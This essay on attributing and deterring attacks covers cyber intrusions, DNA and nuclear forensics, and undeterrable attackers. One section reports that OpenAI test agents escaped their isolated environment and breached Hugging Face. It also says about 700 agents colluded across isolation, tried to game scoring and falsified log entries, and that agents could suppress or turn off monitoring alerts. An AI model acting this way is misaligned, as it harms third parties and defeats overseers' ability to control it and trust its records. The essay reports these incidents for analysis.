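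Believers in punishment cite this case most often, and it is a fairly good one. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported that Chinese intrusions into foreign companies had fallen steeply. But the fall began in mid-2014, just after the charges against the five army officers and more than a year before the agreement. The charges may have helped, but China was also reorganizing its armed forces and fighting corruption within them, and some intrusions may have become harder to detect. By late 2018 American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. That December prosecutors charged two men over a campaign that had reached dozens of companies through the firms that managed their computers. At best, a specific threat against people with foreign business interests produced a few years of restraint over one kind of theft.

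Criminal charges work more slowly. None of the five officers has appeared in an American court. In March 2025 the Justice Department charged twelve more Chinese nationals, including employees of a private company that sold hacking services to the police and intelligence agencies. Such charges mainly restrict where people can travel, but they occasionally lead to an arrest. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man at Milan's airport because the United States had accused him of stealing COVID-19 research in 2020. A five-year delay weakens deterrence for attackers who discount the future, and this man had apparently stopped worrying about arrest.

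Governments may also decide not to punish. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company over Salt Typhoon, a campaign that had penetrated American telephone networks. That August, agencies from thirteen countries warned that the intruders were still active and named the same company as one of three that had helped them. In December the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had shelved a plan to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign to avoid endangering a trade truce. Officials were satisfied that they had identified the culprit, but r fell for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

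Sakellariadis, in *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’*, adds that a government needs to know more than who carried out an attack before it can punish it, and that finding out the rest takes time and discourages it from relying on punishment. It must also establish intent, for example, because someone who has broken into an electricity company's network may be spying or preparing to switch off the power, which would justify very different responses.

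Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* lists three means of restraining attackers, besides punishment, that uncertain attribution doesn't much weaken: good defenses, the damage an attack would do to an economy the attacker depends on, and taboos. China, for instance, may refrain from attacking American banks more because it holds dollars than because it fears American punishment. The absence of a catastrophic cyberattack by a major power is therefore hard to interpret, since we would expect it if punishment worked and also if nobody capable of such an attack wanted to carry one out.

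### If the contest never stops

In "Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace" (2017), Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett argue that deterrence is the wrong approach to most of what happens online. Deterrence succeeds when no attack happens. But states are connected to each other's networks all the time, new flaws appear constantly, and a government that holds back gives up an advantage while its rivals keep working, so there is no quiet period for a threat to preserve. Harknett calls such an environment offense-persistent. The term means that defenders can win particular engagements but the attacker can always come back, not that attacking is easier than defending.

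They recommend competing continuously, by finding intruders in foreign networks, exposing their tools and disrupting their operations before they reach their targets. American military planners adopted much of this in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement". Such disruption is a form of denial, and it needs less certainty than punishment does. Shutting down a server being used for an attack can be justified without knowing which government the attacker works for, although the server may belong to an innocent third party.

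The argument is persuasive about spying. Every large state does it, few would give it up, and a threat to punish it severely would be hard to believe. But constant activity doesn't prove that threats have no effect. Burglaries happen every night in any big city, yet more police means fewer of them. Punishment could likewise be reducing the number of intrusions or keeping their damage below a certain level, and some of the restraint after 2014 looks like that. Fischerkeller and Harknett accept that deterrence can work against attacks equivalent to armed force. They mainly disagree with Lindsay about how much the smaller operations matter in total. If a rival can gain a decisive advantage from ten years of thefts, each too small to provoke a response, then deterring a big attack is only a modest achievement.

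### When the intruders were AI agents

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an intruder had got into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains how the attack worked. Staff used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. They could tell that the attacker was a system of autonomous AI agents, and they reported the intrusion to the police, but they didn't know which model the attacker used. They said it could have been a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or a freely downloadable model without any.

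The attack on Hugging Face came from AI agents run by OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some of their safeguards switched off. The agents were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they got out on July 8, looked for material that might help with their assigned tasks, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face. Even good evidence would have misled investigators who suspected only criminals and foreign spy services.

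OpenAI didn't know either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether any of its own data had leaked. Two days later its monitoring software flagged unusual activity inside its research network, which at first seemed unrelated. While cleaning up on July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already canceled two of them because the attacker had used them. That is how the two companies realized they might be investigating the same event (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI (2026) made its involvement public on July 21, ten days after the first break-in.

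Ten days is quick compared with the earlier cases, but here OpenAI identified itself as the source. Hugging Face might have identified OpenAI without help, since its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account that OpenAI had found. But a criminal who had broken into OpenAI and launched the attack from its machines would have left the same server name behind, and Rid and Buchanan point out that intruders often work from hijacked computers. Only OpenAI's internal records could show that the commands came from its own test.

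Those records were useful only once someone understood them. On June 27, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious network activity to the same kind of test and decided that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July they found that agents had taken over an internal server. The responders repaired the damage, and testing resumed on July 7, the day before the agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signs could have triggered an earlier response.

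### Whoever runs the agents keeps the records

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt checked some of this independently during six days at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

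Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and the reasoning behind them, a kind of evidence that investigators of human hackers almost never get. In Rid and Buchanan's scheme, motive is the question furthest from the evidence. Here the investigators could read that the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test would be scored so that they could cheat on it. They could also read individual agents recognizing that the attack was outside their assignment and joining anyway.

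In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, agents had successfully falsified some entries because they wrongly expected the scoring program to read them. All the falsification the team saw was small in scale and meant to fool a test, not investigators. Still, such transcripts may be unreliable as evidence, because the suspected agent writes part of them.

A larger limitation was that OpenAI decided what the visitors could see and publish. It supplied the data, set the period under review and could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praise its openness. But they did not check OpenAI's own report, the company's investigation or the earlier incidents during training. There was also so much material that they had to leave much of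 the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside researchers to get deep access after serious incidents, and that a full inquiry could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wants the law to require such investigations above a certain level of severity, much as American accident investigators examine plane crashes without needing the airline's consent.

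IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation by California's attorney general that, in June 2026, OpenAI's models reached non-public data on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face had noticed its own break-in, but the Australian government learned of the access only months later. The government had almost no ability to identify the attacker itself, so a in the inequality depended almost entirely on whether the operator looked through its records and told the truth about them.

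California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that its testing was a public nuisance and that it had misled people about safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The figure comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though that doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. The company had made 27 such incidents public by the time of the lawsuit, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. No court had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported.

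California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the total would be $400,000, about the value of the computing credits METR estimates its investigators used. A court could count violations differently, and the lawsuit also asks that OpenAI give up related profits and change how it works. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) presents those changes as the main aim. The changes would probably cost OpenAI far more than the penalties.

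A severe penalty could, however, make the next incident harder to attribute, because most of the evidence came from the company that would pay it. Wijk and colleagues admit to worrying while they wrote that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. Suppose an operator would lose 10 by disclosing an incident, and that an incident it concealed would come to light one time in five. It does better to disclose only if the penalty for concealment is above 50. Raising the penalty for the incident itself to 20 without touching the penalty for concealment would double the amount needed to keep the operator honest. So it makes sense to punish hiding an incident much more heavily than having one, and to raise the chance of discovery by requiring operators to keep records that outsiders can inspect. (Whether the agents themselves could be deterred is another matter.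 The people who run them can be.)

OpenAI is also an unusually convenient suspect because it has a known address, a reputation and a great deal of money, and it cooperated. A criminal who ran similar agents on rented computers would publish no timeline, and investigators would be back to matching servers and code. Lindsay's argument would then need some revision. Large operations used to expose the people behind them partly because they involved many people over a long time, but 700 agents can do in a weekend what once took a staff. There are no colleagues to inform on the person who started the agents and no office to photograph, although the agents still leave traces, as Hugging Face's 17,000 recorded events show.

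Even an operator willing to share its records may not have them. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites in the lawsuit OpenAI's own finding in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. He also alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent got out of its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, he alleges, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened.

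## Tracing biological attacks and smuggled nuclear weapons

A missile's flight path points back to its launch site, and even the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face left behind the name of a server. A pathogen or nuclear device carried to its target by hand may leave no such evidence of its origin. The victims of a pathogen may not know they were attacked.

In the autumn of 1984, about 750 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating at local restaurants. State health officials thought that food handlers with poor hygiene had probably caused the outbreak. A year later, the leader of a nearby religious commune publicly accused some of his followers of causing it, and investigators then found a matching strain in the commune's laboratory. The attackers had hoped to keep voters at home during a county election. Until their leader spoke up, they had almost no chance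 of being caught, because nobody was looking for a culprit.

When an unfamiliar disease appears, investigators have to decide whether it came from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack before they can ask who was responsible. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) lists three cases whose origin they struggled to find: the anthrax letters of 2001, the foot-and-mouth outbreak in Britain in 2007, and COVID-19. In the British case, they traced the virus to a research site with leaking drains but could not establish which of the organizations working there had released it.

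### The anthrax letters

Starting a week after September 11, 2001, somebody mailed anthrax spores to NBC News, the *New York Post* and the offices of two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) reports at least four letters and possibly five. Twenty-two people developed anthrax, 11 in the lungs and 11 on the skin, and five of those with the lung form died.

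The case began as a public health investigation. When doctors diagnosed the first patient, a photo editor in Florida, the US health secretary mentioned that the man had recently drunk from a stream. It was soon clear that the infections were deliberate, because the letters contained written threats as well as spores.

The FBI then spent seven years and more than 600,000 hours on the case, and interviewed thousands of witnesses on six continents, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted For Overstating Science In Anthrax Case* (2011). That is roughly 43 people working full time throughout. The investigation cost $100 million, according to *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley, Turpin and colleagues, 2020).

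Scientists used genetic evidence to identify the spores as the Ames strain, which came originally from a dead cow in Texas and was used for research in a number of laboratories. This pointed to a laboratory but not to a particular one. Microbiologists then noticed that a few colonies grown from the spores looked different from the rest. These colonies carried mutations, and the mixture of mutants worked as a signature for the batch. The FBI collected more than a thousand Ames samples from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask, called RMR-1029, at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. A 1997 record among the FBI documents selected in Rockwood (2011), *The Anthrax Files*, lists a scientist called Bruce Ivins as the flask's custodian.

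Investigators spent years on the wrong man before they settled on Ivins. In 2002 the attorney general publicly called another scientist, Steven Hatfill, a "person of interest". Hatfill sued, and in 2008 the government settled for about $5.8 million and cleared him. That summer, prosecutors were about to charge Ivins when he took his own life. In February 2010, the Department of Justice stated in *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* that Ivins had acted alone. In its case summary, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), the department claimed that investigators had "conclusively determined" by 2007 which batch of spores the attacker had used.

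In 2008 the FBI asked the National Research Council, an independent scientific body, to review the methods it had used to investigate the 2001 anthrax mailings. The council's committee agreed that the spores were the Ames strain. But it concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not definitively establish the origin of the letters, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The mutations were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask, but the investigators had not properly tested whether the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture. If the spores did come from that flask, they had gone through at least one more round of growth after leaving it.

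The committee also noticed that the FBI relied on scientists to supply samples honestly. The FBI accused one of them, Ivins, of submitting a misleading sample. As with OpenAI's records, the people best placed to supply the evidence included the people under suspicion.

Even a perfect match would have identified a flask rather than a person. Other scientists had access to the flask, so the case against Ivins also relied on ordinary detective work, such as records of unusual late-night hours he spent alone in the laboratory. No jury heard that evidence, and some of his colleagues never accepted it. If the FBI was right, the mailer escaped punishment for almost seven years, and a delay that long weakens the threat for anyone who cares less about the future than the present.

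### Reading a designer's habits from DNA

The anthrax mailer used a strain that nobody had engineered. Engineering an organism involves many choices, such as which genes to insert and which standard parts to use, and different laboratories tend to choose differently. Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, call the resulting pattern a "methodological signature". Genetic engineering attribution is the attempt to infer the likely designer from this signature, usually with software trained on sequences whose designers are known.

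Nearly all the research uses plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists routinely engineer. Addgene, a nonprofit repository, stores tens of thousands of them and records which laboratory deposited each one. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network on 42,364 of these sequences from 2,230 laboratories. Its first guess was right 48 percent of the time. They found that often only a combination of choices, each common on its own, identified the laboratory.

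Alley and colleagues improved on this with a larger collection. Their software used each plasmid's sequence and six facts about it, such as the temperature at which its host grows, to assign it to one of 1,314 categories. They did not split plasmids derived from one another between the training and test groups, because the software would otherwise have scored well just by matching near copies.

They then ran a public competition on the same data in 2020, described in *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021). 299 teams submitted entries. The best team identified the right laboratory on its first guess 81.9 percent of the time. Averaging the predictions of the four winning entries did slightly better.

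Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021), in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, compared sequences directly, without a neural network. Their program is less accurate than the competition winners, but it can show which stretches of DNA it used to predict the laboratory.

| Method | First guess correct | Right laboratory among first ten guesses |
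|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt (2018) | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues (2020) | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| Wang and colleagues (2021) | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner (2020) | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four winning entries combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

The early work used a smaller collection, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but the improvement in two or three years is large. It is less clear how well the scores would predict performance in a real investigation.

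One problem is that the software can only choose from a fixed list. Addgene's depositors included 3,751 laboratories, but 2,438 of them had deposited fewer than ten plasmids, too few to train the software to recognize their work, so the researchers put them into one category called "Unknown Engineered". A laboratory that never deposited anything isn't on the list at all. Suppose the court in the timber town, which convicts only when it is more than 75 percent sure, relied on the combined entries alone. Their first guess is right 83 percent of the time when the designer is on the list, so the court could convict only if it was already about 90 percent sure that the designer was on it.

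Investigators also need to know how much confidence to place in a particular answer. A program is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right nine times in ten. Alley and colleagues adjusted theirs until its stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points on average, which made it slightly less accurate. Three of the four competition winners were off by an average of 23.5 points, since the competition rewarded good guesses and ignored confidence. An investigator who has to combine the software's answer with other evidence might reasonably prefer Alley and colleagues' 2020 program, even though it is less accurate than the winners.

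Crook and colleagues think that excluding laboratories may be more useful than naming one. They measured how long a list of suspects must be to include the right laboratory 99 percent of the time. The combined entries needed 177 of the 1,314 categories. That would rule out about 87 percent of the possibilities, which could save investigators years of work, but it leaves a long list. The winning team needed only 11 suspects to include the right laboratory 95 percent of the time, so most of the difficulty lies in getting from 95 to 99 percent.

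Guessing which country a plasmid came from is easier than guessing which laboratory, and might help when the laboratory has never shared its work. Alley and colleagues' program first classified each plasmid as American or foreign, and was right 84 percent of the time. For foreign plasmids, it then chose among 33 countries and was right 76 percent of the time. If the first step was equally accurate for American and foreign plasmids, and errors in the two steps were independent, the program would name the right country for about 64 percent of foreign plasmids. It was least accurate for countries that had deposited few plasmids, and a government with a secret weapons program seems unlikely to deposit many.

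### What has changed since 2021

*PlasmidGPT* (2026) describes a language model trained on 153,208 Addgene plasmids, nearly twice as many as the competition used, and claims the best performance so far at predicting the laboratory of origin. But more plasmids from Addgene don't address the main weakness that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists identified in December 2025, which is that the repository largely lacks engineered pathogens and the laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens. Software trained mostly on plasmids will have limited accuracy on the genome of a virus.

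The Bulletin article proposes starting with viral vectors, which are viruses modified so that they can't replicate and used to deliver genes. Addgene has a little over 1,000 of them. The article estimates that a good system would need ten to a hundred times as many, with at least ten from each of several thousand laboratories. It also calls for sequences from high-containment laboratories, but publishing those would be dangerous, so governments might have to do this work in secret. That would make it harder to persuade anyone outside the government that the results are sound.

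A real investigator must also find out whether anybody engineered the organism. The plasmid tests do not cover this step, because every plasmid in the collection is engineered. The step is harder because attacks are rare. Suppose one suspicious outbreak in a hundred is deliberate, and a test for engineering gives a positive result in 90 percent of deliberate outbreaks and 5 percent of the others. Only about 15 percent of the outbreaks that test positive would then be attacks, which is enough to justify an investigation but far too few to justify retaliation.

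In the first round of a 2026 competition run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, teams had to find pathogens in complicated environmental samples. In the second, they had to work out where engineered pathogens came from. DARPA's *Bio-Attribution Challenge yields tools to define biothreat origins at speed, scale* (2026) reports that the finalists had 24 hours to process between 600 and 800 terabytes of data. Eight teams completed the second round. The deputy program manager said the best methods were "orders of magnitude" better than existing tools.

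This is encouraging evidence that the methods are fast, which matters because health officials may need to act within days. It is weaker evidence that the answers are reliable. DARPA named the winners without publishing how often they found the right source, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory created the data to resemble realistic cases. None of these methods has yet been publicly tested on a real attack with an engineered pathogen.

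### Nuclear forensics

A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, and far fewer people could be behind one than behind a biological attack. The material also carries evidence of its origin. Uranium and plutonium are mixtures of isotopes, forms of an element with different atomic weights, and the proportions depend on how the material was made. In plutonium, for example, they reflect how long the fuel stayed in a reactor. Some isotopes also show when the material was purified. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, so equal amounts of the two mean the plutonium was purified about 14 years earlier. Impurities may give further clues about the plant that processed the material.

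If police intercept nuclear material before anyone uses it, chemists can take their time measuring its composition. After an explosion, they would have to work from debris, in which the remains of the fuel are mixed with new radioactive products and material from the surrounding buildings. They could probably tell soon whether the bomb used uranium or plutonium. To trace the fuel to a particular reactor or enrichment plant, they would need samples or records from that facility for comparison, and governments keep these secret.

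Investigators sometimes cannot trace even intact material. In 1999 Bulgarian customs officers found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a car. American laboratories spent months examining the uranium, its container and the wrapping paper. They estimated when the uranium had been processed but never established where it had come from.

### Could a state hand over a bomb anonymously?

A government might hope to give a bomb to terrorists, let them attack its enemy and escape the blame. Lieber and Press, two political scientists, argued in 2013 that no calculating leader would try this. They point out that the plan makes sense only for a leader who fears retaliation, because one who didn't could attack directly, and that a leader who fears retaliation would be foolish to count on anonymity. (The terrorists themselves might not mind dying, but the leader who owns the bomb presumably would.)

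Lieber and Press draw their evidence from a database of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008. Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?* summarizes their finding that investigators named the perpetrators of about three-quarters of the attacks worldwide that killed more than 100 people, and 97 percent of those that killed ten or more on the territory of the United States or a major ally. Lieber and Press also report that attribution is more likely when more people die, because governments search harder after worse attacks.

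An attack's location seems to matter at least as much as its size, since investigators in rich countries had more success tracing attacks with ten deaths than investigators worldwide had with attacks that killed a hundred. This helps the argument more for an attack on New York than for one on a poor country with a weak police force.

After identifying the group, the victim also has to find the state behind it. Lieber and Press argue in their Belfer Center brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, that this would be easy. Few states sponsor terrorism, most groups have only one or two sponsors, and Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A leader would also entrust a bomb only to a group he had worked with for years, and that relationship would point investigators toward him.

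They give little weight to isotope evidence, because governments have usually solved terrorist attacks with intercepted phone calls, informants, computer surveillance and tips from allies, none of which an explosion destroys. They therefore urge American officials to stop complaining in public about the limits of nuclear forensics, because an enemy who believes the complaints might think an anonymous attack is possible. This fits the finding about crime that a risk deters only people who know about it.

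### Objections to reasoning from ordinary bombings

The 97 percent figure comes from few cases, since attacks that kill ten people in the United States or an allied country are rare. Many of those attacks also came from groups that wanted recognition and had attacked before. A state that secretly arranged a single nuclear attack would want to avoid recognition, so its chance of staying hidden could be much higher than the average for past attackers.

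A database of attacks records whom investigators eventually blamed, but a government may want to respond sooner. After bombs on commuter trains killed more than 190 people in Madrid in March 2004, three days before an election, the Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA. Within days the evidence pointed to Islamist extremists. The case counts as a success for investigators, but retaliating on the first day would have punished the wrong people.

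Identifying an attack's sponsor can take much longer than identifying the group that carried it out. After a bomb destroyed an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988 and killed 270 people, investigators at first suspected a Palestinian group with Syrian and Iranian connections. Almost three years later, prosecutors charged two Libyans. Libya accepted responsibility in 2003, though some people still doubt that investigators found the whole story. Lieber and Press's rates cover only the group that carried out an attack, so they don't measure how often investigators identify the sponsor.

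A short list of suspects also makes it easy to reach an answer without adding evidence that the answer is right. If everybody expects Pakistan to get the blame, a thief who stole material elsewhere, or a government with a secret program of its own, could escape suspicion. The same effect protected the less active arsonist in the timber town.

Lieber and Press consider a deliberate handover, but terrorists might steal the material or buy it from a corrupt official. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes the basic point in its title. Matching the material to a Pakistani or Russian reactor would show where it was made, but might not show how it left. Threatening to punish careless governments as if they had ordered the attack would encourage them to guard their stocks better, but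 it could also discourage them from reporting a theft in time to recover the bomb.

*Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) warned against relying heavily on forensics to deter states that might supply nuclear material. It still recommends building the best forensic capability possible, because a government would need it to decide how to respond after an attack.

These objections weaken the case for retaliating more than the case for expecting deterrence to work. Suppose a leader would gain 10 from an anonymous attack and lose 100 if the victim retaliated. Investigators find the group 73 percent of the time, find its sponsor in half of those cases, and the victim's government then acts half the time. The chance of punishment is about 18 percent, and the leader should still hold back, because any chance above 10 percent makes the expected loss larger than the gain. Lieber and Press can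 therefore be too optimistic about every number and still be right that such a handover is unlikely. But a victim who found a suspect by these methods might be far less certain than it should be before a nuclear strike.

The argument does not apply well to biology. Investigators can start searching for the source only after somebody recognizes an attack, and hundreds or thousands of laboratories may be able to work with a given pathogen. Most of them also have no long-standing ties to a sponsor that intelligence agencies have watched for years.

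### What a tracing result must show

To punish anyone for an engineered outbreak, investigators would have to show that the release was deliberate, that the organism came from a particular laboratory, and that a particular person or government released it. Their overall confidence is the product of their confidence in each step. If they are 95 percent sure that it was an attack, 83 percent sure of the laboratory and 80 percent sure of who released it, they are only 63 percent sure overall, which is too low even for the court in the timber town.

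Other evidence can close the gap, and sometimes a little is enough. To get from 63 to 75 percent, investigators need a clue that is about 1.8 times as likely to turn up if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. To reach 99 percent, they need clues that together are about 58 times as likely. An incriminating message or an unexplained trip might be enough. This arithmetic works only if the original 63 percent is well calibrated and the new clue is independent of the old ones. If detectives looked at the suspect's travel records only because the software had named him, a slightly odd trip counts for less, since many innocent people would have one too.

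How sure investigators need to be also depends on the punishment. A search warrant requires much less certainty than a prison sentence, and a war ought to require more than either. To justify punishing a state, investigators would also have to show that its leaders ordered the attack, since the attacker may be a government scientist acting alone, as the FBI believed Ivins was.

The result must also convince people who don't trust the accuser. A Bulletin article raises the concern that software that names a laboratory without showing why might have relied on a contaminant common in many laboratories. A defense lawyer or a foreign government would want to repeat the analysis, which would require access to the samples and the comparison data.

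Good comparison data helped investigators attribute a chemical attack in Syria. In April 2017, the nerve agent sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria had surrendered its declared chemical stockpile a few years earlier, so international investigators could compare samples from the attack with material known to have belonged to the government. They found a match, and that October they held the government responsible. Russia rejected the finding and vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States had fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days after the attack, without waiting for the investigators' findings.

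## Attackers whom punishment does not move

Even perfect evidence about who planted a bomb or released a pathogen deters only people who fear punishment. On February 18, 2003, a man carried cartons of flammable liquid onto a subway train in Daegu, South Korea, and set them alight. A stroke had left him partly paralyzed, and he later told police that he had wanted to die in a crowded place rather than alone. The fire killed 192 people. He survived and received a life sentence, but the threat of prison can't have mattered much to someone who expected to die.

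### Which part of the calculation fails

A calculating attacker holds back when his expected gain, (1 − d)B − C, is smaller than his expected punishment, a·r·S. Some people accept death or ruin for what the attack will achieve. They may love their lives, but for them B is larger than any S a court or an army could impose. A suicide bomber has already counted his death as part of C, so nobody can add to his punishment by doing more to him.

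S is close to zero for people with nothing left to lose, as it is for a bankrupt person facing a fine. Even a weak motive can therefore be enough for such people to attack. A prisoner serving life without parole, for example, might stab a guard over an insult. Prisons deal with this partly by giving such prisoners visits and paid work that staff can take away, which raises S.

Attackers beyond reach would hate prison, but r is close to zero because nobody can imprison them. The Chinese army officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2014 are beyond reach as long as they stay in China. An attacker whom investigators can't identify is just as safe, because a is close to zero.

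Other people never make the comparison. They may be enraged or delusional, or they may act so quickly that they don't think about prison. The inequality doesn't describe how they decide, so raising a, r or S doesn't deter them.

Real attackers often fit more than one description. In *Agential Risks*, a survey of people who might want to destroy the world, Torres (2016) describes Marvin Heemeyer, a Colorado welder who had fought his town over zoning. In 2004 he drove an armored bulldozer through buildings for more than two hours while police fired about 200 rounds without effect, and then he shot himself. He had planned the attack carefully, so he could certainly reason about means and ends, but he also believed that God had ordered it, and he was ready to die.

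Better detectives and more extradition treaties would deter many attackers who are now beyond the reach of the law, but not someone like Heemeyer. Denial works even against attackers who do not fear prison. After the Daegu fire, for example, South Korean railways refitted their trains with fire-resistant interiors.

### The apocalyptic residual

Bostrom calls the few actors who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". He introduces them with a thought experiment in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could threaten terrible penalties for using one, and nearly everybody would obey, but Bostrom expects that many cities would still be destroyed.

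Bostrom argues that human motives vary so much that, for almost any act, however cruel or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. If a technology is destructive enough and easy enough to use, a great many people will be able to carry out such an act, and some of them will want to. After the first attack, everyone would also know that it was possible. Bostrom concludes that this small fraction "renders deterrence inadequate even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

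Extortion doesn't quite belong on his list of motives. An extortionist wants to live and spend the money, so certain capture would deter him. Good attribution would therefore reduce the number of attackers, perhaps by a lot. The argument requires only that some remain and that, with the technology, those few are enough.

The number of attackers needed to devastate civilization depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15 percent of the world's people die, or if world output falls by more than half for over a decade. One city bomb wouldn't do that, so the easy bomb threatens civilization only because hundreds of people would probably use it. If a bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build and had a yield of only a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. But if the same group could spend that year making a pathogen that kills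 billions, one success would be enough, and Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years.

### One in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is undeterrable in this sense. He has no data for the figure, but it helps show how the risk grows with the number of capable people. If each of n capable people independently has a chance q of being undeterrable, the chance that at least one of them is undeterrable is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

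| People able to attack | Expected number who are undeterrable | Chance of at least one | Chance if the rate is half as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |

This table counts only people who would ignore the threat of punishment, so that threat cannot lower the numbers any further. Keeping the skill rare can lower them greatly. A government that could rely on deterrence when 10,000 specialists had a dangerous ability would be foolish to rely on it once a million people did, even if it could by then identify every attacker.

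These are the chances that such a person exists. He would still have to think of the attack, carry it out and succeed. If only one in ten such people did, the risk from a million capable people would be about 10 percent. But if 1,000 newcomers replace 1,000 of the 10,000 specialists each year, 40,000 people will have had the skill after thirty years, and the chance that at least one of them was undeterrable rises to about 4 percent.

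The last column matters for deciding whether to try to reduce the number of such people. Bostrom thinks that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 to 10 percent. He doesn't know how many attackers a new technology would need in order to devastate civilization, so he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten. If the possibilities span four powers of ten, this saves civilization in 0.3/4, or about 7.5 percent, of the cases in which it would otherwise fall. With three powers of ten the figure is 10 percent, and with six it is 5 percent.

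That reasoning applies to a technology that an average person can use. In the top row of the table, where only specialists can attack, halving the rate halves the risk. Similarly, Bostrom thinks that screening applicants to the relevant laboratories could help a good deal in the first years after a dangerous discovery. The benefit would disappear as the technique became easier, but people could use that time to look for something better.

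### How many people want this?

Torres doubts that many people would press a button that killed everyone. Anyone who did would have to be willing to die and want every other person dead. States don't fit this description, and neither do most terrorists. Al-Qaeda wants to change the world and wants its own side to survive, and a suicide bomber usually believes he is dying for his people.

But an attacker can devastate civilization without wanting everyone dead. Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes wanting human extinction from wanting to kill much of the population, destroy civilization, or set off an apocalyptic war. More people have had these lesser aims. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to provoke a final war from which its leader would emerge as a new Christ. Ted Kaczynski, the American who mailed bombs to scientists and businessmen,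 would have been content to end industrial society.

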